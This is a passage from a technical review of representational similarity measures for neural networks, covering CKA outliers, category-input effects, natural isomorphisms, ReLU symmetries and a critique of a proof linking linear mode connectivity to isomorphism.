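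In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) investigated why the layers within a block resemble one another, while the block in one network does not resemble the block in another network with the same design and a different seed. They already knew that, inside a block, a single principal direction accounts for most of the variance, and they asked what this direction represented. CKA weights directions by variance, so for two such layers it nearly equals the squared cosine between their leading directions.

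Nguyen and colleagues measured how far each test image lay along the first principal component of the layers' representations. Most images were close to zero, but a small group, which they call dominant datapoints, lay orders of magnitude further out than the median. The group was the same throughout the block of similar layers, and its images looked alike. In one 164-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they all had blue backgrounds, while in another with the same design but a different random seed, they had white ones. In networks trained on microscope images of tissue, the dominant images shared other simple properties, such as a clear pink background or large dark spots.

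They then left out the 10 per cent of images that were furthest along the leading direction and computed CKA again. The block vanished in all three of the 164-layer networks they examined, and in one of them leaving out 1 per cent was enough. They used the corrected form of CKA, so small-sample bias was not involved.

This test is less independent than it sounds, because the images were chosen for lying far along the leading direction, so leaving them out was almost bound to weaken that direction. The result does show how few images it takes. In a second test without this weakness, Nguyen and colleagues filled a whole picture with the colour of an image's top left pixel. In the network with the blue group, plain blue pictures produced even larger activations than the photographs they came from, while plain white ones produced much smaller activations. The network with the white group showed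 the reverse.

Changes to training pointed to the same cause. Randomly altering the colours of the training images weakened the blocks. Penalising any layer in which the leading direction held more than 20 per cent of the variance removed them without reducing accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy rose slightly. The network therefore doesn't need the dominant direction to classify well.

This is about as good an explanation of a CKA pattern as the field has. It identifies a cause that experimenters varied in several ways, and it accounts for the failure to match across seeds, because networks trained from different seeds respond strongly to different backgrounds. It doesn't explain why large networks develop such strong responses to plain backgrounds, or why the background is blue for one seed and white for another. Nguyen and colleagues attribute that difference to both the starting weights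 and the order of the training images. They studied large networks trained on small datasets, and note that language models trained on much larger and more varied data need separate study.

The blocks reflect something real in the network, since the activations for those images are enormous and dozens of layers pass them along. But the score describes only a few per cent of the images, so it is a mistake to read it as describing all of them.

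This case gives the sceptic only limited support, because it concerns similarity within a network. Between networks, dominant images tend to lower the score, because they differ from seed to seed. The training methods that suppressed the blocks also made separately trained networks more alike, which suggests that outliers were hiding some of the similarity between these networks.

### Dogs and cars

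Outliers are a special case of a more common problem. If the test images fall into clearly different categories, whole groups of inputs lie far apart, and similarity in how the networks separate the groups can hide differences within each group. To adapt the outlier example, suppose the four original inputs are dogs, on which the units of A and B are uncorrelated, and add four cars on which these units take the same values as on the dogs. Then give each network a second unit that is 3 for every dog and −3 for every car. CKA is now 0.99 over all eight images, although it is still 0 over the four dogs alone.

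*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that the measure and the test inputs produce the similarity whenever researchers test vision models on a wide mix of images, and that CKA then measures shared competence at the task more than shared representation. Its evidence comes from a 2026 contest held by Re-Align, a workshop on representational alignment, with a fixed collection of 141 vision models. Contestants in one track had to find 1,000 images on which the models' representations differed as much as possible, and those in the other had to find the 20 most similar models. The same team led both tracks.

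Its entry for the first track, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, gives the general argument. A representation can be written as $X=M+W$, where each row of $M$ is the mean of the image's category and each row of $W$ is the image's deviation from that mean. With many well-separated categories, $M$ dominates the table of dot products. Any competent classifier will have a similar $M$, so to make the models disagree one should remove it. If all the images belong to one category, every row of $M$ is the same, so centering removes it and leaves only $W$.

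The team therefore used only dogs and their wild relatives, starting with 6,250 ImageNet photographs of 118 dog breeds and seven wild species. They ran these through 25 models of varied design, kept the 5,000 images on which the models differed most, and then searched by computer for the 1,000 that gave the lowest average CKA. On the contest's full set of models, the average across all pairs was about 0.45. Image sets from lower-ranked entries gave averages as high as 0.61 on the same models. The choice of images alone can therefore change the average a good deal.

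It is less clear how much of this is due to using only dogs, because the team also searched for the most divisive images within that category, and the 0.45 reflects both steps. A cleaner test would compare the same models' similarity on random photographs of dogs with their similarity on random photographs of everything. *Dogs aren’t Cars* also claims that the restriction removes the categorical signal entirely. This goes too far, because the 118 breeds are themselves categories in ImageNet, and classifiers trained on it learn to tell them apart. The decomposition above removes the difference between dogs and cars but not the differences between breeds.

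A similarity of 0.45 remained even after a search designed to remove as much similarity as possible. Some of it may be small-sample bias, because the entry describes CKA in its uncorrected form. But with 1,000 images, layers with 100 effective dimensions would score only about 0.09 by chance, which would leave most of the 0.45 unexplained.

In the other track, the team expected vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, to be the most alike. On its own test images, sets of only these models averaged 0.49 or less. *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* reports that a search without such assumptions chose 20 mostly small convolutional networks, which averaged 0.76 in the contest, compared with 0.56 for the baseline entry. *Dogs aren’t Cars* calls this "capacity-forced convergence". According to this explanation, small models lack the capacity for idiosyncratic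 representations, so they rely on the categories that every classifier needs.

That reading fits the idea that categories drive the score, but the contest did not test it, because nobody varied capacity while holding the design fixed. The winning set also includes VGG-11, an old network with more than 100 million weights. A competing entry, *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, scored 0.73 and credited its result to choosing models of similar design.

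Other work also suggests that measured similarity depends on the test inputs. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, note that researchers usually measure similarity on one dataset at a time, and that the result may not hold on another. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* criticizes RSA on similar grounds. It shows that two systems that classify objects can easily obtain high RSA scores, and uses this to question why networks that match the visual cortex on RSA fail to account for most psychological experiments on vision.

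Even if the claim about categories is right, the similarity is real. Two networks that both place dogs far from cars share something that an untrained network would probably not share to the same degree. The explanation is just unsurprising, since both networks learned from the same labels. In effect, the claim shifts the question from the measure to the task. It also explains less about early layers, which come before the network has separated the classes, and about language models compared on web text, where nobody supplied categories.

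### What a score still measures

The case so far treats CKA as a number that incidental factors can inflate. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that CKA also has an exact meaning. They start from the common practice in neuroscience of testing what information a layer contains by trying to read it off with a linear formula.

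Let $z$ be a list of target values, one for each of the $n$ inputs, and let $X$ be the centered representation. A linear readout gives each unit a weight and outputs the weighted sum $Xw$. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights that maximize

$$\frac{1}{n}z^\top Xw-\frac{b}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards outputs that line up with the targets, and the second penalizes large weights. The best weights are $w=X^\top z/(nb)$, so the output is $XX^\top z/(nb)$. Here the table of dot products, $XX^\top$, multiplies the targets. The readout's output for a given input is therefore a sum of the targets of all the inputs, each weighted by how similar the layer makes its input to the given one.

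The same procedure can be applied to a second network with representation $Y$, and the dot product of the two outputs measures their agreement. Averaged over random targets that are uncorrelated across inputs and have equal variance, this dot product is proportional to the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables, which is the numerator of CKA. Normalizing by the same average for each network with itself gives CKA exactly, so linear CKA measures how much the best linear readouts of two layers agree, on average, over random tasks.

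This helps explain the 0.78 from the first section. When the task is to report the first unit's pattern, readouts from both networks produce the right pattern, but B's output is nine times as large because its first unit is three times as strong. When the task is to report the second unit's pattern, the outputs are identical. So the networks contain the same information, and the score falls below 1 because the first pattern can be read from B with smaller weights. CCA corresponds to penalizing the size of the output instead of the size of the weights, which cancels B's advantage and gives a score of 1.

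This partly answers the sceptic, because a high CKA computed on enough inputs does show that simple readouts from the two networks would agree on average. But they can still disagree on particular tasks. In the outlier example, the readouts from A and B agree on almost every random task because nearly all of them respond mainly to the fifth input. They differ on the simple task of separating the first two inputs from the next two, with targets 1, 1, −1, −1 and 0. A's readout gives the two pairs different values, while B's best readout is 0 for every input. A therefore has the information for this task and B has none, even though their CKA is 0.999.

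The random tasks also differ from most real ones because they assign unrelated targets even to similar inputs. A real task usually gives two photographs of beagles the same label. Harvey and colleagues describe best-case and worst-case scores as alternatives to the average, and suggest that fixed sets of tasks may suit particular comparisons better. They are also cautious about inferring function from geometry, and cite earlier work in which recurrent networks solved a task with similar dynamics but different geometry.

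Their second result concerns the Procrustes distance, which is the difference that remains after rotating one layer's points to match the other's as closely as possible. If this distance is small, after suitable normalization, the average difference between readouts must also be small. The converse holds only when the difference between the two tables is concentrated in a few dimensions. When it is spread over many, the readouts can agree well on average while the shapes differ considerably. The Procrustes distance is therefore the stricter measure, and a small distance between two layers gives the sceptic less reason to doubt that they are similar.

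Another reply is to change the measure and check which similarities remain. In *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) keep only each input's nearest neighbours in the table and set all other entries to zero. They then scale each row to the same total so that a remote input can't count for more than any other. When they moved two clusters of points apart, CKA fell, while their measure levelled off at a higher value. In a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, CKA showed the familiar block structure, but the neighbour-based measure did not. This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' account, in which the blocks depended on a few inputs with very large activations.

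Comparing neighbours isn't the best approach for every kind of network, however. Islam and colleagues also ran Klabunde and colleagues' benchmark, which tests measures in six ways, such as whether they can tell apart networks trained with different amounts of label corruption. Islam and colleagues' measure had the best average rank on image models, but CKA clearly did best on language models. On networks that process graphs, several measures based on local structure did about equally well.

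Neighbour-based measures can directly test the sceptic's claim, because a regularity that appeared only under CKA would be suspect. Wolfram and Schein's finding about layers at proportional depths passes this test because they measured shared neighbours. Two random sets of ten neighbours from their 2,048 texts would share about 0.05 texts on average, compared with seven in the ice-climbing example. Outlier effects and diagonal bias in CKA cannot explain that overlap. The choice of texts is harder to rule out as a cause, since the pattern was clearest on web text.

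## The view that similar networks are naturally isomorphic

Every measure in the last section compares two layers with a number that depends on the test inputs and on how much weight each direction gets. Chen and colleagues instead propose a yes-or-no criterion, which is whether the two networks are naturally isomorphic. We can explain what this means with a very small network.

### Architecture, weights and translation

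Networks A and B each have two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In network A, each hidden unit receives one of the inputs with weight 1, and the output is three times the first unit plus the second. In network B, the first hidden unit's incoming weight is 3 instead of 1, and the output is the sum of the two units. Given the input (2,2), A's hidden activations are (2,2) and B's are (6,2), but both networks output 8.

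A category is a collection of objects with arrows between them. Two arrows that meet end to end combine into one longer arrow, and each object has an identity arrow that changes nothing. The architecture of A and B is a category with three objects (the input, the hidden layer and the output) and two basic arrows, one for each set of weights. At this stage the arrows are placeholders that show which layer feeds which, but not the values of the weights.

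A functor maps one category into another and preserves identities and combinations. Here, the objects of the second category are spaces of activation values, and its arrows are functions between them. A's weights define a functor that sends the first placeholder to A's actual first layer and the second placeholder to the function $3h_1+h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the hidden activations. B's weights define another functor on the same architecture, so training is a search for a good functor.

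A natural transformation from B to A consists of one translation $\tau$ for each object. With $f_1$ and $f_2$ for A's layers and $g_1$ and $g_2$ for B's, the picture is

$$\begin{array}{ccccc}
\text{input} & \xrightarrow{\;g_1\;} & \text{B's hidden layer} & \xrightarrow{\;g_2\;} & \text{output}\\
{\scriptstyle\tau_0}\downarrow & & {\scriptstyle\tau_1}\downarrow & & {\scriptstyle\tau_2}\downarrow\\
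\text{input} & \xrightarrow{\;f_1\;} & \text{A's hidden layer} & \xrightarrow{\;f_2\;} & \text{output}
\end{array}$$

Each square must commute, meaning that both routes from its top left corner to its bottom right corner give the same result. Let $\tau_0$ and $\tau_2$ be the identity, and let $\tau_1$ divide the first unit by three. In the left square, the input (2,2) becomes (6,2) in B and then (2,2) after translation, which is also what A's first layer produces. In the right square, B turns (6,2) into 8, while translating first gives (2,2), which A also turns into 8. The squares commute for every input because tripling a number before a ReLU has the same effect as tripling it afterwards. Since each translation is reversible, the translations form a natural isomorphism.

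Chen and colleagues describe the objects as the shapes of the input, the layers and the output, such as a 3 × 224 × 224 array of numbers for an image. Taken literally, this description would make two layers of the same shape a single object, with a single translation for both. In their diagram, the layers are separate objects, as the definition requires.

For a plain chain of layers, the categorical vocabulary adds little to the equation for each square, but it is more useful when an architecture branches. With a residual connection, for example, the translations at both ends of the shortcut have to agree, or the sum would mix two different translations. Most other work on categories and neural networks has different aims. The survey *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (Crescenzi, 2024) does not include comparing separately trained networks among its four themes, which are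 gradient-based learning, links with classical computer science, models that learn functors, and diagrams of architectures.

### What happens at the two ends

In the notation of the second section, where $a_l(x)$ and $b_l(x)$ are the activations of A and B at layer $l$, Chen and colleagues call the features functionally equivalent if

$$\tau_{l+1}(b_{l+1}(x))=f_{l+1}(\tau_l(b_l(x)))$$

for every input in the data and every layer from the first hidden one onwards. An earlier version of the definition required only that each $\tau_l$ be invertible, which let in the lookup tables of the second section. The version published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024 requires an invertible linear transformation, so lookup tables no longer qualify.

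This equation requires that B's activations, once translated, pass correctly through A's layers. The translated activations need not match A's own activations for the same input, because the definition does not fix the translation at the input. Suppose network C has the same hidden layer as A but the output $h_1+3h_2$. If the translation swaps the two inputs and the two hidden units but leaves the output unchanged, every square between C and A commutes. Yet on the input (2,0), A outputs 6 and C outputs 2. The definition does not fix the translation at the output either, so a translation can swap the labels. A classifier that calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat would then be equivalent to an accurate one.

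*The Representation Theory of Neural Networks* (Armenta and Jodoin, 2020), an earlier algebraic treatment, does fix the ends. It describes a network as a quiver, which is a directed graph. A representation of a quiver assigns a vector space to each vertex and a linear map to each arrow. (This algebraic use of "representation" is unrelated to matrices of activations.) Each vertex is one unit with a one-dimensional space, so the linear map on an arrow is multiplication by a single number, the weight. The paper attaches the activation functions separately, as loops on the hidden vertices.

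A translation between two such networks multiplies each unit $v$ by a nonzero number $\tau_v$. For the squares to commute, a weight $w$ on the arrow from unit $u$ to unit $v$ has to become

$$w'=w\cdot\frac{\tau_v}{\tau_u}$$

and an activation function $\sigma$ at $v$ has to become $\tau_v\,\sigma(z/\tau_v)$. If $\sigma$ is a ReLU and $\tau_v$ is positive, the function comes out unchanged. If $\tau_v$ is negative, it becomes a flipped ReLU that keeps the negative numbers and discards the positive ones. Armenta and Jodoin require $\tau_v=1$ for every input and output unit, and they prove that isomorphic networks then compute the same function. The proof moves through the network layer by layer. Each unit's activation in the second network is $\tau_v$ times its activation in the first, because the factor from the previous layer cancels the division in the new weight. At the output the remaining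 factor is 1.

Armenta and Jodoin's isomorphism is narrower than Chen and colleagues' in one respect. Each unit can only correspond to the unit at the same vertex, so swapping two units is not a translation. Armenta and Jodoin also don't offer their theory as an explanation of why trained networks resemble each other. They say they study architectures and the forward pass of data, not learning. *Hidden Activations Are Not Enough* (2024) builds on their definition to assign each input a quiver representation that describes what one network does with it.

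The argument about outputs also applies to whole layers. If the translation is the identity at the input, the squares imply that $a_l(x)=\tau_l(b_l(x))$ at every layer. If it is also the identity at the output, the two networks must make identical predictions, so a single input on which they disagree rules out an exact isomorphism. The four classifiers in *Convergent Learning* differed slightly in accuracy, so at least some pairs could not be isomorphic in this sense, however similar their layers were. Two networks with equal accuracy are also not isomorphic in this sense if they make different mistakes.

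So we have to choose whether to fix the ends or leave them free. If we leave them free, networks that give different outputs can count as the same. If we fix them, almost no two separately trained networks will count as the same. Chen and colleagues object to zero distance because it hardly ever occurs, but this objection therefore applies to their own definition too, since it requires squares to commute exactly.

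### Which translations can pass through a ReLU

Suppose that we translate a hidden layer before its ReLU by applying an invertible matrix $M$ to the incoming sums $z$. For the square around the ReLU to commute, there must be an invertible matrix $N$ with

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Mz)=N\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$$

for every $z$. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of matrices $M$ with this property the intertwiner group of the activation function. For ReLU, they show that it contains only reorderings of the units, positive rescalings of individual units, and combinations of the two.

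To see why, suppose a row of $M$ has a negative entry for some unit. Set that unit's $z$ to −1 and all the others to 0. The ReLU turns this $z$ into a list of zeros, so the right-hand side is zero, but the row with the negative entry gives a positive number on the left. So $M$ has no negative entries. Now suppose a row adds two units together. The sum is 1 for $z=(1,0)$ and 0 for $z=(1,-1)$, but the ReLU turns both into $(1,0)$, so no $N$ can produce both values. The same thing happens with any two positive entries in a row if we choose the numbers to cancel. Each row therefore has a single positive entry, and since $M$ is invertible, these entries lie in different columns, so $M$ only reorders the units and rescales them by positive factors.

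The argument covers every possible $z$, but a particular dataset may never produce the cases it relies on. For instance, some unit may always be positive. A few more translations may then be possible if we consider only that data.

Other activation functions let through different sets of changes, according to Godfrey and colleagues' calculations:

| Activation function | Linear changes that pass through |
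|---|---|
| None | Any invertible change |
| Sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) | Reordering |
| ReLU | Reordering, positive rescaling of single units |
| Leaky ReLU (shrinks negative numbers instead of deleting them) | The same as for ReLU |
| Gaussian bump | Reordering, flipping signs |
| A power such as $x^3$ | Reordering, rescaling by any nonzero factor |

Godfrey and colleagues tested the result for ReLU on small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They changed the incoming weights of one layer, froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The later layers could compensate for most of the effect of a random reordering with random positive rescaling, but accuracy fell significantly more after a random rotation. A rotation before the ReLU changes which information the ReLU deletes, and later layers can't restore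 it.

A second experiment varied the activation function. In some networks, single units match concepts that people recognise, such as an object or a texture, more often than random mixtures of units do. Godfrey and colleagues found fewer such matches as they rotated a layer of a standard 50-layer network away from its original units. When they removed the ReLU at that position and retrained the network, rotation no longer made a difference. So the ReLU seems to make the individual units special, as the calculation suggests, although the altered network also had far fewer interpretable units even before rotation.

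### Isomorphic layers with a low CKA

Unlike natural isomorphism, CKA is unaffected by rotations, which do not commute with a ReLU, but is affected by rescaling single units by positive factors, which does. For example, networks A and B above are naturally isomorphic, with the identity at the input and output, and they give the same output for every input. But on the inputs (2,2), (2,0), (0,2) and (0,0), their hidden layers are the two layers compared in the first section, which have a CKA of 0.78.

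The gap can be much larger. Suppose we multiply one unit in a layer of $p$ uncorrelated units of equal variance by some factor, and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor. The network's function stays the same, but as the factor grows, CKA between the old layer and the new one approaches $1/\sqrt{p}$, which is 0.1 for 100 units. So corresponding layers of two networks that are isomorphic in the strictest sense can score as low as many unrelated layers.

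A CKA of 1 doesn't guarantee an isomorphism either. If network D has the same hidden layer as A but outputs the sum of the two hidden units, the CKA between the hidden layers is 1. But on the inputs (2,0) and (0,2), A outputs 6 and 2, while D outputs 2 both times. If both networks receive the same inputs without translation, no translation of D's output can recover A's, because it would have to map 2 to both 6 and 2.

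The effect of rescaling is easy to remove from a comparison. Godfrey and colleagues divide each unit's centered activations by their overall size before comparing layers, and Klabunde and colleagues describe the same normalization for the Procrustes distance. This normalization would raise the 0.78 to 1.

Training may also remove some of these differences in scale. Many training methods include weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. The first hidden unit has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3 in A, and the reverse in B. Both sums of squares are 10, but two weights of $\sqrt3$ would compute the same function with a sum of 6. Weight decay would therefore pull both networks towards the same weights, and CKA between them would rise to 1. Godfrey and colleagues list as a limitation that their theory describes the symmetries of an architecture but not how training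 breaks them. Rescaling therefore probably lowers CKA less often in practice than the algebra permits.

Godfrey and colleagues tested how much of the difference between trained networks reordering and rescaling account for. They trained pairs of small convolutional networks from different seeds, to an accuracy of about 91.3 per cent, and stitched them together using only these two operations. In 32 such pairs, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers they tried. Unrestricted affine maps did better and almost preserved the original accuracy. Affine maps of very low rank did significantly worse than reordering and rescaling, even though they have more adjustable parameters, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

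In a 20-layer residual network, they also replaced the ReLU with leaky ReLUs that shrank negative numbers by varying amounts. The accuracy losses stayed similar until the function no longer shrank negative numbers at all. The layer then effectively has no activation function, so under the theory any invertible map should pass through it. This correct prediction of where the pattern breaks is some evidence for the explanation, though the explanation covers only the form of the translations and not why the networks match in the first place.

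In a ReLU network, a natural isomorphism that holds for all possible activations must consist of reordering and positive rescaling, because only these operations give the same result whether they are applied before or after the ReLU. Stitching with these operations lost an appreciable amount of accuracy, so the networks are at best roughly isomorphic in the sense Chen and colleagues propose. The unrestricted maps that worked better cannot be part of an exact isomorphism of this kind.

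*Relative Representations* (2024) makes a stronger claim for these symmetries, describing them as a theoretical explanation for why networks with different initial weights develop similar representations. But the symmetries only establish that an architecture can express one function with many different weights. They would be the same even if every training run produced an unrelated function. They can explain why two networks that compute the same function may still have different activations, but not why two training runs should arrive at nearly the same function or reach it by similar steps.

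### From a flat line between weights to an isomorphism

Chen and colleagues link their view to trained networks through linear mode connectivity (LMC). Two networks have this property if the loss stays about constant as we move in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's. Separately trained networks usually lack it, but some pairs gain it when we reorder the units of one network to match those of the other. The paper's Proposition 2.2 states that if network A and a reordered network B satisfy LMC, there is a natural isomorphism between A and B. If this were true, researchers could establish that two networks have functionally equivalent features by measuring LMC.

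The first line of the proof in the ICLR version uses a stronger property than LMC, layerwise linear feature connectivity (LLFC). Two networks satisfy LLFC if averaging their weights also averages their activations at every layer. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLFC and reported that it held, up to a scale factor, in nearly all layers of networks that satisfied LMC. The paper proved only that LLFC leads to LMC. If both networks rank the correct class first for some image, so does any weighted average of their outputs. The averaged network can therefore misclassify an image only if at least one of the two does, so if each has an error rate of at most $\epsilon$, the averaged network's error rate is at most $2\epsilon$.

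LMC does not imply LLFC in general. Suppose A and B are identical except for one hidden ReLU unit that does not affect the output, with an incoming weight of 1 in A and −1 in B. The loss is constant along the line between them, so LMC holds. For an input of 2, the unit's activation is 2 in A and 0 in B, which average to 1. In the averaged network, the unit's weight is 0, so its activation is 0 instead of 1 and LLFC fails.

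Let us grant LLFC anyway and follow the proof. Consider a linear step in which the networks multiply their activations $Z_a$ and $Z_b$ by weight matrices $W_a$ and $W_b$. For every mixing proportion $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, LLFC requires

$$(\alpha W_a+(1-\alpha)W_b)(\alpha Z_a+(1-\alpha)Z_b)=\alpha W_aZ_a+(1-\alpha)W_bZ_b$$

If we multiply out the left side and collect terms, everything cancels except

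$$(W_a-W_b)(Z_a-Z_b)=0$$

The proof is correct up to this point, but it then concludes that $W_aZ_b=W_bZ_b$, meaning that both networks' weights give the same result on B's activations. This doesn't follow. For example, if $W_a=1$, $W_b=2$ and $Z_a=Z_b=1$, the product is zero because the activations are equal, but $W_aZ_b=1$ and $W_bZ_b=2$.

This case occurs at the first layer of every pair of networks. Both networks receive the same input, so $Z_a-Z_b$ is zero there and the equation holds for any weights. If the proof's step were valid, any two networks would have the same first layer. The other half of the proof concludes that A's ReLU has the same effect on B's activations as B's ReLU. This is true, but only because a ReLU has no weights and is the same function in both networks.

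The proof fails, and the proposition is also false. Suppose that the inputs are pairs of positive numbers, so that the ReLU never changes anything. In network A, both hidden units copy the first input. In network B, the first unit copies the first input and the second unit copies the second. In both networks, the output equals the first hidden unit. The loss is constant along the straight line between the two networks' weights, and averaging the weights averages the activations at every layer, so LMC and LLFC both hold exactly. But A's two hidden units are always equal, so its activations lie on a line, whereas B's can be any pair of positive numbers. No invertible linear map can take B's activations to A's, even if we also translate them. So there is no natural isomorphism if we include the square from the input to the hidden layer, as naturality requires.

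It seems reasonable to object that the second hidden unit shouldn't count, since the output doesn't depend on it. Excluding unused units would be one part of repairing the proof, which would also need LLFC as an explicit assumption and a replacement for the faulty step. The obvious replacement is to assume directly that $(W_a-W_b)Z_b=0$. But since the networks have the same input, this forces them to have the same activations at every layer, so after reordering they would be indistinguishable on the data.

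Zhou and colleagues found that connected networks are not like this. They compared the activations of linearly connected networks by cosine, both for pairs that shared the first part of their training and for pairs with reordered units, and the activations clearly differed in direction. They report this to show that LLFC is not trivial, but it also contradicts what Chen and colleagues' proof would establish. An isomorphism that rescales individual units is still possible, because rescaling could also change the cosine, but the proof provides only reorderings.

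A more useful theorem would probably be approximate. Suppose that every square commutes up to an error of at most $\epsilon$, that the input translation is the identity, and that no layer of A stretches distances by more than a factor of $K$. Let $e_l$ be the distance between A's activations and B's translated activations at layer $l$. Each new layer stretches the existing error and adds its own, so

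$$e_{l+1}\le K e_l+\epsilon$$

Over ten layers, the mismatches add up to at most $10\epsilon$ if $K=1$, but the bound rises to $1{,}023\,\epsilon$ if $K=2$. A small mismatch at each layer can therefore leave the final predictions unconstrained, unless $K$ is small or $\epsilon$ is tiny. To support Chen and colleagues' claim, one would have to derive a small $\epsilon$ from LMC or LLFC, and neither property seems to provide one. The alternative is to measure $\epsilon$ directly, with translations fixed on one set of inputs and tested on another.

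### Duplicate features within one network

Most of Chen and colleagues' experiments concern isomorphisms from a network to itself. The identity is always one, and they argue that there are others only if two units in some layer have the same activations, so that swapping them makes no difference. They define a layer's feature complexity as the number of units in it, counting duplicates once.

This again depends on whether the input is fixed. If a network adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, we can swap the inputs together with the hidden units and every square commutes, although the two units are not duplicates. If we fix the input and allow only reorderings, the claim is correct. Feature complexity also does not account for other kinds of redundancy. A layer with units $u$, $v$ and $u+v$ has a complexity of 3, though the third unit adds no information.

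To find duplicates, Chen and colleagues use a method called Iterative Feature Merging, which needs no data and no retraining. It compares the weights of each pair of units in a layer. With $r_m$ for the list of unit $m$'s incoming weights and $c_m$ for its outgoing weights, the distance between units $m$ and $n$ is

$$D_{mn}=\lVert r_m-r_n\rVert^2+\lVert c_m-c_n\rVert^2$$

The method merges the closest pair of units by adding their incoming weights and averaging their outgoing weights. If the units are exact duplicates, this preserves the network's function, because the merged unit's activation is twice as large and its outgoing weights are half the original total. The method repeats this until the smallest distance between units in the layer exceeds a fraction $\beta$ of the largest. Chen and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.2.

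The method removed a much larger share of parameters on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, which has far more images and classes. On CIFAR-10, merging left VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, with 23.03 per cent of its parameters and lowered its accuracy from 93.51 to 91.78 per cent. The method could remove up to 60 per cent of the parameters of ResNet-18, a residual network, with little effect. Larger networks tolerated more merging, and the VGG networks had the highest feature complexity in their middle layers. On ImageNet, the method removed only about 5 per cent of the parameters of VGG networks and about 10 per cent for ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues suggest that the harder task requires more varied features.

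As evidence that the merged units were equivalent, they swapped matched units in VGG16 and measured accuracy along the straight line between the original and swapped weights. Accuracy stayed about constant, but it fell when they swapped the same number of random units instead. In the last convolutional layer, the smallest distance between two of the 512 units was $2\times10^{-15}$.

These experiments show at most that the networks have more units than they need. They don't test whether two separately trained networks match, because a network could match another perfectly, or not at all, however many duplicates it contains.

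They may not even show that the redundant units are duplicates. If two units have incoming and outgoing weights close to zero, $D_{mn}$ is close to zero regardless of what the units respond to. Merging them barely reduces accuracy, and swapping them changes almost nothing, because neither contributes much to the output. Suppose a layer has two strong units with incoming weights (1,0) and (0,1) and outgoing weights of 1, and two weak units with incoming weights (0.1,0) and (0,0.1) and outgoing weights of 0.1. The weak units respond to different inputs, just as the strong ones do. But the distance is 2 between the strong units and 0.02 between the weak ones, so the method merges the weak pair at every $\beta$ that Chen and colleagues tried.

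Their training settings make such units plausible. They used weight decay of $10^{-4}$, momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell twice over 150 epochs. At the initial rate, a weight changed only by decay shrinks by about 0.01 per cent at each step. With batches of 128 images, a common choice, it would end up at about 4 per cent of its starting size. Smaller batches would mean more steps and smaller weights. The squared distance between two such units would fall to about 0.14 per cent of its initial value, which is probably below even the strictest threshold. Decay at this rate doesn't account for a distance as small as $2\times10^{-15}$, but it is also hard to see why two useful units with different starting weights would agree so closely.

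However, some of the merged units were evidently not dead. Chen and colleagues used gradients to visualize which parts of an image activated several groups of merged units in the middle of VGG16. One group responded to the cabins of trucks, another to wheels, and a third to legs on horses, cats and dogs. But these are selected examples, and they don't show how much of the 77 per cent reduction came from real duplicates.

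The low figure for ImageNet is also consistent with both readings, because a network that needs more varied features will have fewer duplicates and fewer idle units. A direct check would be to delete the units instead of merging them. If accuracy stayed as high as it does after merging, most of them were idle. Another check would be to train without weight decay. A third would be to compare the units' activations on real images, since two idle units need not respond to the same things.

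The distance between equivalent units can also be large. Suppose one network contained both A's version of the first hidden unit, with weights 1 and 3, and B's version, with weights 3 and 1. The two units would make the same contribution to the output, but the distance between them would be 8. The method therefore doesn't detect the ReLU symmetry that makes A and B isomorphic unless it first balances each unit's incoming and outgoing weights.

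Duplicates could still matter for comparisons between networks. If one network has two copies of a feature $u$ and one of $v$, and the other has one copy of $u$ and two of $v$, no reordering matches their units, although the networks use the same two features. Merging duplicates in both networks before looking for translations would remove this obstacle. Feature complexity would then also predict that separately trained networks match better after merging than before.

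## Tests of whether two networks match layer by layer

The proof that LMC implies a natural isomorphism fails, but trained networks may still match approximately. Researchers have tested this mainly by reordering one network's units to fit another's, or by feeding one network's activations into another. The results depend heavily on the networks' width and on how flexible the map between them is.

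### Reordering the units

Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a different one. In network A from the previous section, the first hidden unit receives the first input and has an outgoing weight of 3, and the second receives the second input and has an outgoing weight of 1. Suppose we average A with a copy whose hidden units are in the opposite order. In the averaged network, both hidden units receive half of each input and have an outgoing weight of 2. For the inputs (2,0) and (0,2), A and its copy output 6 and 2, but the averaged network outputs 4 both times. If we put the copy's units back in A's order before averaging, the result is the same as A.

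Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that the order of the units is also what separates most networks trained from different seeds by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method. If so, some reordering of one network should remove the loss barrier between the two. With $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ for the weights and $L$ for the loss, the barrier is

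$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le 1}\Big[L(\lambda\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\theta_B)-\lambda L(\theta_A)-(1-\lambda)L(\theta_B)\Big]$$

Trying every ordering of the units is impossible, since even a small network with three layers of 512 units has about $10^{3498}$ orderings. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) proposes three ways to find a good one.

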